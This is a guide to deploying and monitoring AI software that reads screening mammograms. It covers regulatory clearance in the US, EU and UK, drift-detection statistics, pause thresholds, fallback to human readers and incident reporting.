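At the default setting, the software would flag more than a fifth of healthy women. That rate may be acceptable when a radiologist checks the marks, but it would send too many cases to arbitration if the software acted as a separate reader. The FDA cleared both products only as aids to a physician who reads every examination, so neither clearance supports using the software to replace a reader or to report examinations as normal without a physician's review.

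A clinic should ask for the product's labelling before it signs a contract, because the labelling gives more information than the public summary. The regulation requires the labelling to include the situations in which the software may fail, the compatible machines, and results broken down by factors such as patient characteristics and equipment.

### Changes to the software after clearance

A predetermined change control plan lets a company agree with the FDA in advance on certain changes to a cleared product. The company describes each planned change, how it will test the new version and what result it must reach. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another 510(k). In Innolitics' count for the second quarter of 2026, 12 of the 86 records mention such a plan. Lunit INSIGHT DBT 1.2 does not have one, according to 510k Database's *K253796 Lunit INSIGHT DBT (V1.2)*.

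Even without a plan, some changes are too small to need a new submission, though FDA rules require the company to review and document them. A clinic can therefore receive changed software that no regulator has examined. The contract should guarantee notice of every change and time to test it.

Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology AI, asked the FDA in October 2025 to exempt some products from 510(k) review. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's reasons. Carey describes another reason. The petition had argued that radiologists would readily notice if the software got worse, but a radiologist often can't tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy. Any clinic that relies on its radiologists to notice a fault has the same problem.

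### European certification and the AI Act

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. For nearly all diagnostic AI, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) must first assess the company's evidence and quality system. The EU generally has no public equivalent of the FDA's 510(k) summary for such software, so a buyer has to ask the company for its clinical evaluation.

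The AI Act adds a second set of rules. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an AI medical device that a notified body must assess automatically counts as high-risk. Its maker must meet requirements on training data, risk management, documentation, human oversight, logging, accuracy, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. Industry groups had lobbied to have the device rules alone cover these requirements, but lawmakers kept both sets of rules.

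These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, was in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The often-quoted date of 2 December 2027 is for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties generally apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly.

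In December 2026, a supplier can't cite compliance with the AI Act's high-risk rules as evidence that a regulator has checked its product against them. The rules may also change again before they apply. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the medical device rules the main framework and limiting the AI Act's role. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the coming revision of the device rules to settle how they will work alongside the AI Act.

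### The UK National Screening Committee

In the UK, permission to sell a device is separate from the decision to use it in the national screening programme. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, has not recommended AI for reading mammograms. As of August 2026, the committee's *Breast cancer* page still gave its 2021 review's conclusion that more evidence was needed, and referred to the EDITH trial.

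The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021) states that AI might reduce work, missed cancers and unnecessary recalls, but might also increase them. The committee lacked prospective studies, had no good UK evidence and had little information on different ethnic groups. Research since then has filled some of these gaps, but the committee has not yet published a new recommendation. During the consultation, one respondent suggested introducing AI gradually, first to sort examinations and then as a second reader. The committee replied that this was unlikely to be feasible because each use needs its own studies.

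Merron (2026) gave a more optimistic account in *Breast Cancer*, a parliamentary answer of March 2026, writing that an AI assistant can now make a preliminary check that a radiologist verifies, whereas two radiologists used to review each scan. Merron also acknowledged that no formal assessment is complete. Kelly and colleagues, also writing in March, state that the NHS programme requires two human readers. They add that, when they ran their study, the programme's software could not record AI results automatically and required a reason for each recall, which their AI did not provide. An NHS service should therefore not treat a device's legal approval as permission to drop a reader outside a trial.

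### What to record after installation

The service should keep a log of every examination with the screening round, the machine and its software version, the AI version, the score, the threshold and each reader's decision. It can then calculate the following:

| When | What to measure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Examinations without an AI result, by reason | A failed connection or an image format the AI can't read |
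| Daily | Distribution of scores, by machine | A change in the images or the software |
| Daily | Recall rates of the AI and the first reader, by machine | A shift that now affects decisions |
| Monthly | Arbitration rate, and the share of AI flags that arbitrators accept | More false alarms, or readers losing trust |
| Monthly | Biopsy results, and cancers that readers found but the AI did not flag | A fall in sensitivity |
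| After one to three years | Interval cancers, with the AI's earlier score and marks | Cancers that the whole service missed |

A missing AI result must never count as a normal one, so those examinations should go to human readers automatically.

The service can track the AI's scores by dividing those from the silent-running period into ten bands with equal numbers of examinations. If scores remain stable, each band will hold about a tenth of new examinations. If the lowest band holds a fifth, scores have probably fallen, even if the AI's recall rate has hardly changed. The service should record the AI's recall rate separately from the final one, because arbitrators may dismiss a surge of false alarms, keeping the final rate steady while their workload doubles.

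Running each new AI version on stored mammograms of known cancers can reveal a software fault immediately, but not a fault in a new mammography machine. The UK committee warned that such a test set can be used only a limited number of times, because choosing between versions on the same cases inflates the chosen version's score.

### Why missed cancers take so long to detect

To compare two periods, a service can estimate the number of cases it needs in each:

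Cases per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the change. The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%:

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196 women with cancer

At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, about 33,000 screens are needed in each period to include that many. For a rise in recall from 4% to 8%, every screened woman counts as a case:

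7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0016 = 549 women

| Change | Cases per period | Screens per period |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | 682 cancers | about 114,000 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 196 cancers | about 33,000 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% | 29 cancers | about 4,800 |
| Recall rises from 4% to 5% | about 6,700 women | about 6,700 |
| Recall rises from 4% to 8% | 549 women | about 550 |

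A service that screens 500 women a week would notice a doubling of the recall rate within about a week, but it would need well over a year to confirm the ten-point fall in sensitivity. By then, the AI would have missed about 20 more cancers than it would have at its earlier sensitivity. If the service has a baseline long enough to know the earlier sensitivity almost exactly, it needs only about 86 cancers, or 14,000 screens, after the change. But the calculation assumes that the service knows about every cancer, and cancers missed at screening are diagnosed only later.

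The recall rate can give an early warning because the service knows almost immediately whether each woman has been recalled, but a steady rate is very little evidence that the AI is still finding cancers. In the earlier example, the AI flagged 545 of 10,000 women, including 48 of the 60 with cancer. If its sensitivity fell from 80% to 60% and its specificity stayed the same, it would still flag 533 women. To detect that difference from the recall rate alone, the service would need more than half a million screens in each period.

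Interval cancers are the most direct evidence of missed cancers, but they take even longer to measure. At the English rate of about 3 per 1,000 women, detecting a 20% rise would take about 143,000 screens in each period, then a wait of up to three years. Few services could do this alone, so national programmes need to pool results by AI version and type of machine.

Monitoring is hardest where the software clears examinations without a human reader. The service could have people read a random sample of them, but in the German programme only about one in 5,800 examinations that the AI tagged as normal showed cancer. The service would need to sample about 46,000 cleared examinations in each period to reliably detect even a tripling of that rate.

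### Setting limits for a pause

Kelly and colleagues found that both the AI's and the readers' results varied markedly from week to week, which makes gradual drift hard to see. A service that tests for a change every week at the 5% level will also get a false alarm in most years. With 52 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 93%. Limits of three standard errors on either side of the expected rate reduce this to about 13%:

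Limits = expected rate ± 3 × √[rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of examinations]

If an AI normally flags 6% of women and the service does 500 examinations a week, the limits are 2.8% and 9.2%. If the rate doubled to 12%, the service would have about a 97% chance of noticing in the first week. For a machine that takes only 100 examinations a week, the service would need about four weeks of data to have a similar chance. A rate below the lower limit is as serious as one above the upper limit.

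To monitor sensitivity, the service can check each successive group of 12 cancers that readers found independently of the AI, and raise an alert if the AI failed to flag five or more. If the AI normally flags 90% of such cancers, chance alone will trigger an alert in only about one in 230 groups. This rule catches only large failures. If sensitivity falls to 60%, each group has a 56% chance of triggering an alert, but if it falls to 80%, the chance is only 7%.

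Each service has to set its own limits before going live, but these are reasonable starting points:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Results attached to the wrong woman, or missing results treated as normal | Stop the AI everywhere at once |
| AI recall rate outside the three-standard-error limits on one machine | Stop using the AI on that machine |
| Five or more of 12 reader-found cancers not flagged | Stop the AI everywhere and review the cancers |
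| Unannounced change to the AI or a mammography machine | Stop using the AI on the affected machines until a silent run is complete |
| AI recall rate between two and three standard errors from normal for two weeks | Investigate, but continue |

The radiologist in charge of screening should decide whether to pause the system, with a named deputy for absences. Any reader or radiographer should be able to ask for an immediate pause. The supplier can help find the cause but should have no veto, because a pause may cost it money. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, EU hospitals will also be legally required to suspend any system they have reason to think presents a risk.

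### Returning to human reading

How hard it is to pause the AI depends on the work it was doing. An American clinic whose radiologist reads every examination can hide the AI's marks. A European service that uses AI as its second reader has to find a person to do that read, which adds 500 reads a week if the service does 500 examinations. If it has let its reader numbers fall to match the lower workload, it can't pause safely. The service should keep enough trained readers or have an agreement with a neighbouring service, and practise the switch once before going live. If it still lacks capacity, sending fewer invitations for a while is safer than continuing to use a faulty system.

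The service also needs to review examinations from before the pause that the fault may have affected. If the fault began three weeks before the pause, it affected about 1,500 women, of whom about nine would have cancer. Readers should start with any examinations that the AI cleared alone, then give a second human reading to those where the AI was one of the two readers.

During the pause, the AI can keep running silently so the team can find the fault and test the repair. The radiologist in charge should resume clinical use only after the AI passes the same checks as a newly adjusted threshold.

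### Reporting incidents

Radiology AI can fail without anyone noticing, as the RSNA pointed out when it opposed the Harrison.ai petition. A cancer that the software failed to mark looks like any other missed cancer. Staff should report patterns as well as single cases, such as several missed cancers on one machine or a jump in flags after an upgrade. They should save the original images, scores and marks, along with all version numbers, before the supplier changes anything.

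The report should go to the manufacturer, the organisation that runs the screening programme and, where the law requires it, the device regulator. If a device may have caused a death or serious injury, a US hospital must tell the manufacturer within ten working days. It must also report deaths to the FDA within that time. In the UK, staff can report device problems to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency through its Yellow Card scheme. In EU countries, the national device authority receives the reports. If the look-back finds that a woman's diagnosis came late, the service should tell her.

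Near misses are also worth reporting, because other clinics with the same equipment can prepare for a problem only if they hear about it. The Scottish machine upgrades and the excess flags in London harmed nobody because the AI was not influencing care, but the same shifts in live use would have sent many more women to arbitration.

Before buying, a clinic can search the FDA's public databases for recalls and adverse events involving the product and its earlier versions. In some 510(k) summaries, companies also report whether the predicate, the earlier device used for comparison, has been recalled. DeepHealth reports no design-related recall of the Saige-Dx version that preceded the one cleared in June 2026, but that record covers less than a year of sales. Finding nothing in the databases is weak reassurance, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and reported.
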